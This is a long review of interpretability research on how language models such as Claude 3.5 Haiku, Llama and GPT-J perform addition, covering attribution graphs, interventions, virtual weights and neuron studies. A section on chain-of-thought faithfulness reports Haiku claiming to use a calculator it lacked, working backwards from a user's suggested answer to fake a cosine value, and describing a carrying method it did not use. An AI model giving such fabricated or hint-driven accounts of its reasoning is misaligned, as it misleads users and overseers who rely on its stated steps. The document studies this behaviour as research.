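Automatic labels can also miss a unit's role in addition. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for neurons that contribute to answers with a particular last digit. They scored each neuron by the chance that its contribution is larger on a random sum with that last digit than on a random sum without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One neuron scored 0.990 for answers ending in 7. Its automatic description was about the format of years in texts on US presidents or historical timelines. The example years in the description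 ended in 7, which hints at the neuron's role, but the label would not lead anyone to look for arithmetic.

A wrong label changes the explanation drawn from a graph, but not the graph's edges or the result of an intervention such as suppressing the 6+9 feature. With the mistaken label, the graph would have seemed to show Haiku going from the operands' last digits to the last digit of the sum without a lookup step. In this case, the parallelogram constraint would at least have given a reason to doubt the label.

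Outside arithmetic, researchers usually have neither a complete list of inputs nor a constraint of this kind to check against. They cannot, for example, run Haiku on every request it might refuse. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much worse for dozens of slightly different refusal features, and they suspect that labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" group features with different roles. Both are conjectures, but the mistakes with addition make them plausible.

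Arora and colleagues' scoring method could catch some of these errors, because it also includes prompts on which a unit is inactive. If it scored units by their activity and counted ties as half, a perfect 6+9 feature that responds to both 6+9 and 9+6 would score only 0.6 as a detector of sums ending in 5. However, researchers can only score units for properties they have already thought of.

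## From 36+59 to 95: how the features connect, and the tests of it

Operand plots show what each of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features responds to, but not how the features connect. To find the connections, Ameisen and colleagues traced the attribution graph for `calc: 36+59=` back from the answer, 95. Their simplified diagram has three paths from the operands to the answer: one for the last digit, one for the rough size of the sum, and one of moderate precision. Lindsey and colleagues describe the same graph with only the last-digit and rough-size paths, which are enough to follow the calculation.

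The last-digit path starts at the operand tokens, where an "ends in 6" feature is active on 36 and an "ends in 9" feature is active on 59. Attention carries this information to the = position. There, an "add something ending in 9" feature feeds the lookup-table feature for 6+9, which feeds "sum ends in 5". The path doesn't depend on the tens digits, so it could also work for 16+29.

The size path has a similar layout. At the = position, the feature labeled "add something near 57" feeds "near 36 plus near 60", which feeds "sum near 92". The labels are only approximate, so their numbers don't sum exactly (36 and 60 make 96).

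Neither path determines the answer by itself. "Ends in 5" leaves 20 possible sums, from 5 to 195, and "near 92" leaves a band of neighbouring numbers. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. It is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. The size path only has to narrow the sum to a window of ten consecutive whole numbers, because any such window includes exactly one number that ends in 5. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would work as well as 92, since 95 would still be the closest number ending in 5.

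Small networks trained on modular addition also find the answer as the one number that several sets have in common. In Haiku, one of those sets is a range of magnitudes, which the small networks can't use because their numbers wrap around.

The two paths combine by adding to the scores (logits) of candidate answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sum ends in 5" adds 4 to the logit of every number ending in 5, and the size features add 3 to the logit of 92 and half a point less for each step away, down to zero. Then 95 gets 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, while 85 gets 4 and 92 gets 3. Haiku's graph also has a "sum ends in 95" feature, where the two paths meet just before the output.

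### Where the carry goes

The size path works with the whole operands, so the 6 and the 9 count towards its estimate, and a sum near 92 is already in the nineties. The graph has no separate carry step. In the column method, the tens digits of 36 and 59 add to 8, and the carry from 6+9 raises this to 9.

The size path needs some information about the units digits as well as the tens digits. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can come to anything from 80 to 98, so the tens digits alone can't distinguish 85 (32+53) from 95 (36+59). Rough information about the units would be enough. If the features placed each operand within 2 of its true value, the estimated sum would be off by at most 4, and the last digit would always determine the answer. If the size path failed badly, the model should still get the last digit right but miss by exactly ten, answering 85, for example.

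When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36+59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer, it described a different method, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as in the shorter prompt. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights to predict text better.

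The graph can't rule out a carry, because the error nodes could include a carry signal that the CLT failed to capture. But the features in the graph are enough, in principle, to get 95 without one.

### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed supernodes in Haiku itself. They set each one to the negative of its original activity, froze the attention patterns, and recorded the effects on later supernodes and the answer.

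Suppressing "ends in 6" also suppressed the rest of the last-digit path, which consists of the 6+9 features, "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 95". The size path, including "sum near 92", stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The drop in the 6+9 features is weak evidence for the graph, since freezing attention makes such direct effects almost automatic. The other two results are more informative: the size path survived, and only the last digit of the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important check of a graph, partly because this artefact does not affect outputs.

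Neither of two simple rules explains both answers, 98 with the 6 suppressed and 91 with "ends in 9" suppressed. If the model added the remaining digit to itself, 9+9 would explain the 8 in 98, but 6+6 would give 92 instead of 91. If it counted the missing digit as zero, the answers would be 99 and 96. Ameisen and colleagues advise skepticism about such numerology. No real sum produces a feature at minus its normal activity, so 98 and 91 may not be the answers to any particular sum.

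The model answered 98, although 88 is the number ending in 8 that is closest to 92. If "near 92" had been the only size signal, a model with the final digit fixed at 8 should have answered 88. Other features presumably promoted numbers in the nineties. The path of moderate precision could have done this, as could the feature that promotes numbers starting with 9.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the opposite test, suppressing the low-precision features for either operand ("near 30" for 36 or "near 59" for 59). This suppressed the approximate lookup-table features and the features for the size of the sum, but did not affect the last-digit path. Together with the first result, this is good evidence that the paths are separate. If both depended on a general signal that the prompt is a sum, suppressing one should have weakened the other. Because attention was frozen, however, the experiment can't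 detect whether one path influences the other by changing where the model attends.

The remaining interventions acted later in the calculation. Suppressing the 6+9 lookup-table features spread the answer over a range of 5. This fits their place in the graph, since without them the model could still estimate the sum but not find the exact number. The range is narrower than the window of ten that would be enough to fix the answer once the last digit is known, which suggests that the remaining features are more precise than this sum requires.

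Suppressing "sum ends in 95" spread the answer over a wider band, which Ameisen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the "near 92" features. This result is a little harder to interpret because "sum ends in 5" comes earlier in the path and should still have favoured 95 over its neighbours. One possible reason 95 did not stand out is that a negative value for "sum ends in 95" lowers the score of 95 rather than just removing the feature's support for it.

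### Virtual weights and interference

These tests all concern 36+59. The graph for that sum can't show whether a 7+8 feature also feeds "sum ends in 5", because the 7+8 feature isn't active on that prompt. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

These are the virtual weights that Dunefsky and colleagues had derived for transcoders that write to a single layer. A CLT feature *s* may write to several layers before a later feature *t* reads, so its virtual weight adds up all the decoder vectors in between:

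*V*ₛₜ = (Σᵢ *d*ₛᵢ) · *e*ₜ

Here the *d*ₛᵢ are those decoder vectors and *e*ₜ is the encoder vector of *t*. Suppose a 6+9 feature writes to three layers before a sum feature reads. If the three decoder vectors have dot products of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 with the sum feature's encoder vector, the virtual weight is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5.

These weights only describe effects within one token position. They cover how a lookup-table feature at = feeds a sum feature at =, but not how attention moves information about the 6 there from the token 36.

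Two features can also have a large virtual weight between them that never affects the output, because the features are never active together. Such weights arise because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so the decoder vector of one feature inevitably overlaps with the encoder vectors of many unrelated ones. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows how interference arises, using the tiny networks from earlier research on superposition. It treats such a network as a circuit that copies each property from input to output. Ideally, every property would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all the others. If the network squeezes five properties into two dimensions as a pentagon, the weights between neighbours are 0.31 and the weights between the other pairs are −0.81. Only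 five of the 25 weights belong to the intended circuit, and ten of the other 20 are nearly as large in magnitude.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. One is the difference between a network's actual weights and the ideal weights it would have if it didn't have to fit more features than it has dimensions. Under the other, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't make the network's predictions worse.

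*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applied the second definition to a trained one-layer language model. When the current token is "IN", the model's largest direct virtual weight to any next token favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. In other cases the largest weights were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to parts of Chinese characters. A weight's size is therefore some indication of whether it is useful, but not a reliable one.

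18L shows signs of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from its addition graphs and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, since the sample may have missed rare texts in which both features are active.

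### The map for all 10,000 sums

For addition, much of the interference is simple to remove. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, because a feature that is inactive on sums can't affect them. In 18L, going from the 10 million features of the largest CLT to the 2,931 on the interactive map reduces the possible pairs from about 50 trillion to 4.3 million.

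The filter can miss some interference. For example, features for 6+9 and for 7+7 each respond to many sums but never to the same one, so a weight between them could still be interference. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues found that most of the remaining connections made sense given the two features' operand plots.

Throughout the map, "add" features feed lookup-table features, and groups of lookup-table features feed sum features of different precision. These combine into more precise sum features and then the answer. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from 6+9 features, 7+8 features and similar ones. The lookup-table features are the kind of intermediate step that the parallelogram constraint requires.

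Many features also affect the answer directly, without going through later features, in the direction their operand plots would suggest. Low-precision features promote numbers in their range, and the 6+9 features promote numbers ending in 5. The 6+9 features therefore act on the answer both directly and through the sum features, which may partly explain why suppressing them has such a visible effect.

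The map extends the account from one sum to the full range, but the evidence for it is weaker. The suppression experiments intervened on Haiku itself as it computed 36+59, while the map only describes weights in a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues note that a general algorithm inferred from such weights isn't necessarily the one the original model uses.

### Weighting connections by how often they matter

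Most features don't come with a convenient set of 10,000 prompts. For those, Ameisen and colleagues adjust each virtual weight according to how often the two features are active together in ordinary text. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERAₛₜ = *V*ₛₜ × E[*f*ₛ *f*ₜ] / E[*f*ₜ],

where *f*ₛ and *f*ₜ are the activities of the source and the target, and E is the average over all tokens in a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activity, with each token counted in proportion to the target's activity. An earlier version, which Dunefsky and colleagues also used, counts the source's activity equally wherever the target is active at all. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to give weak activations less weight because they are often polysemantic.

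An invented addition example shows how the measure works and where it goes wrong. The target is a "sum ends in 5" feature with an activity of 1 on each of the 1,000 sums that end in 5. A 6+9 feature has an activity of 3 on 200 of these sums, so its average over all 1,000 is 0.6.

| Source | Virtual weight | Average activity when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6+9, in either order | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
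| "This is a math problem" | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 7+7 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The math-problem feature ranks first by TWERA despite its tiny virtual weight, because it is strongly active on every sum. Ameisen and colleagues observed the same effect in real features, where many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. TWERA therefore removes interference but also changes which of the other connections look important. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA depends on the choice of dataset, so it is no longer a purely weight-based description of the model.

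TWERA can also miss inhibition. Since 7+7 ends in 4, a 7+7 feature could usefully switch off "sum ends in 5". If it succeeds, the two features are never active together, so TWERA gives the connection a value of zero, as it would for interference. A map filtered by TWERA could therefore show how features promote the right digit but omit how they rule out the wrong ones. The map restricted to addition features keeps these negative weights, but it can't show which of them matter.

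Turner and colleagues deal with this by calculating what the target's activity would have been without the source. Suppose "sum ends in 5" has a threshold of 2 and would receive an input of 2.5, but the 7+7 feature lowers that input to 1.5, which keeps the target off. Without the 7+7 feature, the target's activity would have been 2.5 instead of 0, and they attribute that difference to the connection. They used this method for some of the weights in their one-layer model and also measured how much of each effect reached the output.

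Even with better filtering, that small model was still hard to interpret. Expressed as virtual weights, its 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million connections. Turner and colleagues could delete the 70% with the least effect on the output while raising the loss by only about 0.01. Yet in a random sample of all the weights, nearly half helped the model's predictions on average. Keeping only those with a statistically clear benefit would still leave tens of millions to interpret. The researchers suspect that finding better units would help more than refining the filter.

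*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared TWERA with a method that ranks weights by learning which connections to keep. The test used a toy network like those of Olah and colleagues, with 128 properties. The learned ranking separated useful weights from interference more cleanly than TWERA or the raw weights did, and removing some of the interference lowered the network's loss. The result is promising, but the network's intended circuit was known in advance.

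### A graph of heuristics

Before the circuit-tracing work, Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each favour some answers. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules in Haiku and also traced the connections between them. They call this a "graph of heuristics" because simple rules about the operands feed more complex rules about the result.

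Almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore conclude that the model, as seen through a CLT, uses several intermediate heuristics instead of a coherent program with one confident output.

That description fits the individual features better than the whole calculation. No single rule gives the sum, but the exact last digit and an estimate less than five away from the sum always determine it, and Haiku gets all 10,000 sums right.

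## The same features in other texts, longer calculations and other models

The 6+9 feature that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 also fires on texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues closely read samples of ordinary text on which the feature was active, and often found that the next number should end in 5 because of an unstated addition of a 6 and a 9.

### Additions without a plus sign

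One of these texts is a list of citations that ends with the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837. The year comes next, and Haiku predicts 1995. If a journal publishes one volume a year, starting in the year *F*, then volume *v* appears in the year

(*F* − 1) + *v*.

*Polymer* started in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The citation contains the 36, but the model has to supply the 1959 from what it learned about the journal in training.

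The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features that Lindsey and colleagues recognised from their graphs of plain sums. It also contains two groups of features for journals, one for those founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0. These groups provide the missing operand in the two forms that the 36+59 circuit uses, a rough size and a last digit.

Suppressing the 6+9 feature had little direct effect on the year, but it changed the prediction indirectly, through the sum and output features. The researchers then replaced the 6+9 features with features for 9+9. The model predicted 1998, which ends in 8 as expected, since 9+9 is 18. This result also counts against the simpler explanation that the model copied the year from an earlier citation in the text, dated 1995, because copying wouldn't explain why a different lookup-table feature leads to 1998.

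The feature also fires in a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurement periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the current one starts at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. In a table of business costs, the feature fires where a column goes from $26,880 to $35,820. The 6 and the 9 presumably come from the thousands, since the cost starts at about 26 thousand and rises by about 9 thousand. Lindsey and colleagues give the step as $8,970, but the last two steps in the column are $8,940. The evidence from the tables is weaker than the evidence from the citation, because it shows that the feature was active but not that the prediction depended on it.

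In each of these texts, the model has to determine that it should add, and which numbers to add, before the addition features can contribute. How it does this for journals, star tables and budgets is still unknown. Lindsey and colleagues say that citations like the one for *Polymer* are relatively common in the public datasets they used. Such texts may therefore have contributed as much as written sums to the training of the feature.

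### A sum inside a longer calculation

In all these examples, the sum is the answer. But in the line of Python code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the model needs the sum, 9, only as an intermediate result. Haiku correctly continues the line with 27.

In the graph for this prompt, the 4+5 features raise the score of 9 as the next token, as they would in a plain sum, and also feed later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Which effect prevails depends on a set of features for the type of expression, which respond to signs that the calculation has another step.

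A feature's threshold is enough for this, just as it keeps the 6+9 feature off unless both digits are present. A feature for multiplying 9 by 3 could stay off when only the 4+5 features feed it, and fire when the expression-type features feed it too. It would then raise the score of 27 above that of 9 only on the longer expression.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model may reuse its lookup-table features this way in many calculations, but they call the graph only suggestive. If their account is right, suppressing the expression-type features should make Haiku answer 9.

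*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, studies intermediate results with a different method. It identifies a set of internal representations, called the J-space, that a model is ready to put into words. According to Anthropic's summary, patterns in the J-space causally affect how well Claude does on multi-step tasks that it solves silently. The model can also use one pattern for many purposes, such as recalling France's capital, currency or continent once "France" is active. If the J-space contains the intermediate result 9 in (4+5)*3, replacing it with an 8 should change the answer from 27 to 24.

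### When the written steps match the computation, and when they don't

Models usually solve harder problems by writing out their steps, called a chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if the written steps reflect how the model got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check for faithfulness on one problem Haiku can solve, the square root of 0.64, and one it can't solve directly, the cosine of 23,423.

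For the square root, the graph shows a real calculation. The model gets its answer by computing the square root of 64.

For the cosine, Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, and the researchers conclude that the model was probably guessing, though they can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. The model could have improved its guess slightly by favouring values near 1 and −1, where the cosine changes slowly. About 29% of all angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, while only about 6% have one between −0.1 and 0.1.

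In another version of the cosine problem, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 radians and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph shows the model working backwards from the user's answer. It divides 4 by the 5 from the next step and gives the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true cosine is about 0.755, so a reader who checked this step might take 0.8 for the true value, rounded.

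Lindsey and colleagues tested the backwards path by suppressing its features. Suppressing "say 8" or the feature for 4/5 = 0.8 made answers beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. Each suppression also weakened later features in the path, but some of those drops were inevitable because attention was frozen.

A simpler test gave more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on a transcoder. The researchers changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's written steps consistently ended at whatever answer the user gave. In the square root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer.

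Both problems were somewhat artificial, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the hint, because that depends on where the model attended.

### What models report about their own sums

Haiku's explanation of 36+59 is unfaithful in a different way from its cosine calculation, where the false steps came before the answer and led to it. For 36+59, Haiku gave the answer and then described carrying the one, a step that doesn't appear in its graph, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer.

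Nothing in the explanation itself gives the mismatch away, because carrying the one is a valid method and leads to 95.

The mismatch may arise because the model adds two small numbers without using the J-space. According to Anthropic, Claude can speak fluently and recall simple facts without it. If addition works the same way, the model could not readily describe the features that produce 95, and its explanation would have to come from somewhere else, such as the many textbook explanations of addition in its training data. This is a conjecture, but it fits what Lindsey and colleagues propose.

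Training might improve a model's accounts of its own computation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, and whether access to its own internals gives a model an advantage over other models trained to explain them. Addition would be a convenient case for such training, because operand plots show exactly which sums activate a feature. A brief search found only one comparison of a model's account of its own addition with its internal computation, Lindsey and colleagues' single conversation with Haiku.

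A model that writes out the columns before it answers can read the carry from its own text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests the use of written carries by giving the model a four-digit addition with some of the columns already worked out, one line per column. The researchers change the carry into the next column and leave the rest of the arithmetic as it was. If that column is 6+8 with a carry of 1, a model that uses the carry should favour 15 over 14. They compare the probabilities of 14 and 15 at several stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This experiment can show whether the model uses the written carry, but it doesn't test what a model says about a sum it did in one pass.

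### Attribution graphs of arithmetic in open models

All the attribution graphs described so far in this section trace Claude 3.5 Haiku. A brief search found no published study that traces a written sum in Gemma, Llama or Qwen with an attribution graph and tests it, although anyone can trace a sum in Gemma or Qwen with the public tools. Users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review by several laboratories, and some of those may well be of sums. The search also found nothing on subtraction or calendar arithmetic, but it did not target them. The nearest case that Lindsey and colleagues describe in the review is a comparison of years in GPT-2, which involves no addition.

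*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traces how Gemma 3 4B answers an addition problem shown as an image of the unfinished equation 1+2. In the lower layers, the researchers found features for numerals, including one for numbers from 0 to 5. Other features responded to groups of three objects or to the area around 3 on a chart's axis. In higher layers, they found features for mathematical operations. They also report features for ranges of digits and for modular patterns, similar to those in Haiku.

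The researchers suggest that the model computes the sum partly with visual features, but a single graph of 1+2 is weak evidence for that. A feature for "3" might help compute the answer or only represent it after the model has computed it, and the researchers acknowledge that they find these hard to tell apart. Varying the operands, as Ameisen and colleagues did with Haiku's 10,000 sums, would help to distinguish them. The researchers report no intervention on the sum. They did intervene on other images, for example by swapping features for Mars with features for Earth, but they used a model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, so those interventions don't directly test the original Gemma.

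*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuits for addition mod 113 in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The reported circuits range from 49 nodes in the smallest GPT-2 to 347 nodes and 8,923 edges in Llama 70B. According to the paper, they use waves, as the small networks trained on the same task do.

This is hard to accept. Their main score divides the circuit's accuracy by the full model's accuracy, but they don't report the latter. GPT-2 learned to predict web text, so it may do little better than chance at arithmetic mod 113. A circuit that also performed at chance would then score close to a perfect 1. They also say the waves' frequencies correspond to the divisors of 113, but 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and 113. At frequency 113, every number lands on the same point of the circle, so that wave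 carries no information. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used frequencies such as 14 and 35.

The method also differs from Anthropic's, because Uddin and colleagues train what they call cross-layer transcoders to reconstruct each layer's own hidden state. This makes the transcoders closer to sparse autoencoders. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits leave out attention and that their validation may be circular, since they tested the circuits with the same kind of ablation they used to select them. The paper is therefore not good evidence that large language models add mod 113 with waves.

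### Separate circuits for separate digits

Interventions on plain neurons give better evidence about open models. Baeumel and colleagues studied sums of three-digit numbers in two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2 7B, which all encode each of these numbers as a single token. They looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one column. For example, 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 all have 7+1 in the units column, so a neuron that is about equally active on all three, but differently active on other sums, probably responds to the units. They scored each neuron by how well its activity separated groups of sums like this one.

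They then ran the model on one sum while replacing the activity of one group of neurons with its activity on another sum. For example, replacing the units neurons' activity on 347+231 = 578 with their activity on 261+512 = 773 should change only the last digit and give 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the expected number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
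| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the most effective cutoff for each group of neurons. The groups are also large, covering about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B. When the researchers replaced the units neurons in that model, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability and the expected answer gained 31. About 30 points went to numbers that did not combine digits from the two answers. The neurons therefore favour particular columns, but the columns are far from cleanly separated.

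Subtraction gave broadly similar results in the same models, but it seems to rely on mostly different neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the 100 highest-scoring neurons for addition and the 100 for subtraction overlapped by 19% for the units and 9% for the tens.

The results on carrying are the most useful to compare with Haiku. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units neurons' activity from 347+415 = 762, where 7+5 produces a carry, into 347+231 = 578. If those neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units neurons evidently determine the last digit but not the carry, which must come from elsewhere. Haiku's circuit would behave the same way in this test, since its estimate of the sum's size doesn't depend on the last-digit path.

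Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in Llama that fires when the result is between 900 and 999. They interpret it as part of the circuit for the hundreds digit, but it could equally be a feature for approximate size, so it doesn't show that Llama has a size path like Haiku's. They selected their neurons on sums without carries, where the hundreds digits of the operands determine the range of the result. Including sums like 456+478, where the hundreds digits add up to 8 but the result is 934, could distinguish the two interpretations.

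### When each digit is a token

Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models write their answers one digit at a time, so they can't use part of Haiku's method. A rough estimate of the sum is enough for Haiku because it combines the estimate with the exact last digit in a single token. To write 95, a model with digit tokens must first output the 9, and a rough estimate may not be enough for that. For example, 36+53 = 89 and 36+54 = 90 differ by only 1 but have different first digits.

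The first digit depends on whether 6 and 9 add up to at least 10 and so produce a carry, but not on the exact last digit. A single feature could compute the carry in one step by adding a contribution from each digit and applying a threshold, without the lookup table needed for "ends in 5". In the next pass, the 9 is already part of the text, so the model needs only the last digit. An attribution graph for the 9 might therefore show mostly tens digits and a carry, while the graph for the 5 might show something like Haiku's last-digit path.

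When adding two-digit numbers, looking at the next column is always enough to determine the carry, but longer numbers can require looking further. In 147+255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead and guess when that column adds up to 9.

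To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from a model's internal state, on the states of Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B just before each model wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. The probes recovered the first digit with high accuracy and the second less well. For the last digit, accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer (guessing would give about 10%). In Llama 3 8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes recovered every digit well.

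The models' mistakes also fit this explanation. Gemma and Mistral usually got the first digit right when the digits in the next column were enough to determine the carry. They struggled when those digits added up to 9, whether the units produced a carry, as in 246+155 = 401, or not, as in 256+142 = 398. The small transformer that Quirke and Barez trained on multi-digit addition had trouble with similar sums.

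The match in overall accuracy is less convincing. The researchers calculate that a model looking one column ahead would get 97.4% of first digits right, which is close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6% without an example in the prompt. But they treat the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. If the digits are evenly distributed, 10 of the 100 pairs add up to 9, so the expected accuracy is 95%. Gemma does better than that, and with one example in the prompt it reaches 98%. It may have a little more information about the last column than the proposal allows.

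Looking one column ahead is less reliable when there are more numbers to add. With four operands, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and more column totals do not settle its value. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. All three models became much less accurate as the number of operands increased.

Baeumel and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma 2 9B that fits the same idea. Just before the model writes the first digit of a three-digit answer, 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons per layer respond to the hundreds column. The group that responds to the tens is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks sharply, and no group responds to the units. They suggest that the tens neurons check for a carry, but they did not test this by intervening on those neurons. Replacing the hundreds neurons changed the first digit almost every time, as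 expected when most of the neurons in those layers are replaced.

Other researchers have looked for the digits and the carry directly. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma 2 2B at the = position on 800 sums of three-digit numbers and found that the representations of individual digits become easier to separate in later layers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers the carry from a model's mistakes. It assumes that the model missed a carry if a digit is 1 too low, and that it added a carry that wasn't there if the digit is 1 too high. This only works if the model adds the digits within each column correctly.

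It also works only if the model carries. For 36+59, a missed carry would give 85, but Haiku would also give 85 if its estimate of the sum's size were ten too low, even though its graph contains no carry.

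## Circles, helices and heuristics: what other methods find in large models

Other models also often give answers that are off by exactly ten. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Of its wrong answers that are numbers, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested whether missed carries explain these errors. If so, the answers that are ten too low should come mostly from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more, but the paper reports no significant sign of this.

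GPT-J's logits rise and fall across the candidate answers with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 get nearly as much support as 95. The logits are also slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why the model answers ten too low more often than ten too high.

Researchers who studied GPT-J and similar models without transcoders have described addition both as a collection of simple rules and as a combination of waves, and Haiku's circuit resembles both descriptions.

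### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the rules that four models use for arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training on arithmetic and tested all four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, activation patching identified a circuit of most of the MLPs but only a few attention heads, each of which copies information from one position to the final position. When the researchers mean-ablated everything else, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on their measure, which is based on the logit of the right answer.

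Linear probes could read the answer at the last position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The researchers therefore examined the MLP neurons in those layers and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to achieve high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation.

They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands. Many plots showed a recognisable rule. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range, so it helps with 226−68 = 158. Neurons that respond to only one operand often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

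To classify the neurons, Nikankin and colleagues listed rule types based on the plots. For each neuron and rule, they compared the prompts that activated the neuron most with the prompts that fit the rule, and counted an overlap above 0.6 as a match. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule.

Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules matter. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. In the second, they removed neurons for all the rules a given prompt fits. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules the prompt doesn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

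Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do sums by adding up small contributions from many memorised rules, rather than by memorising the sums themselves or following a robust algorithm. They call these rules a "bag of heuristics". The sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

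The ablations are good evidence that these neurons matter for the sums their rules describe, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the rule types from patterns that people recognise easily, and some of those patterns fit either account. A neuron for "the first operand is even" follows a rule, but it also responds to a wave with a period of 2, so a network that used the Clock algorithm would contain neurons like it too.

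### Rough size and remainders

A few months earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had looked directly for periodic patterns in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (48 layers, about 1.5 billion parameters) on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93", with operands up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of new sums right.

They converted the residual stream after each layer into scores for the candidate answers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top candidate was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. They then scored the output of each MLP and attention layer separately. When the problem was to add 15 and 93, some layers raised the scores of all the numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. The MLP in layer 33, for example,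 raised the scores of even numbers.

A Fourier transform across the candidate answers separates these two kinds of support. Long waves add support across a broad range of numbers, while short waves add it to numbers with a particular remainder. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long or the short waves, dividing them at a period of about 10, and measured the model's accuracy.

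| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

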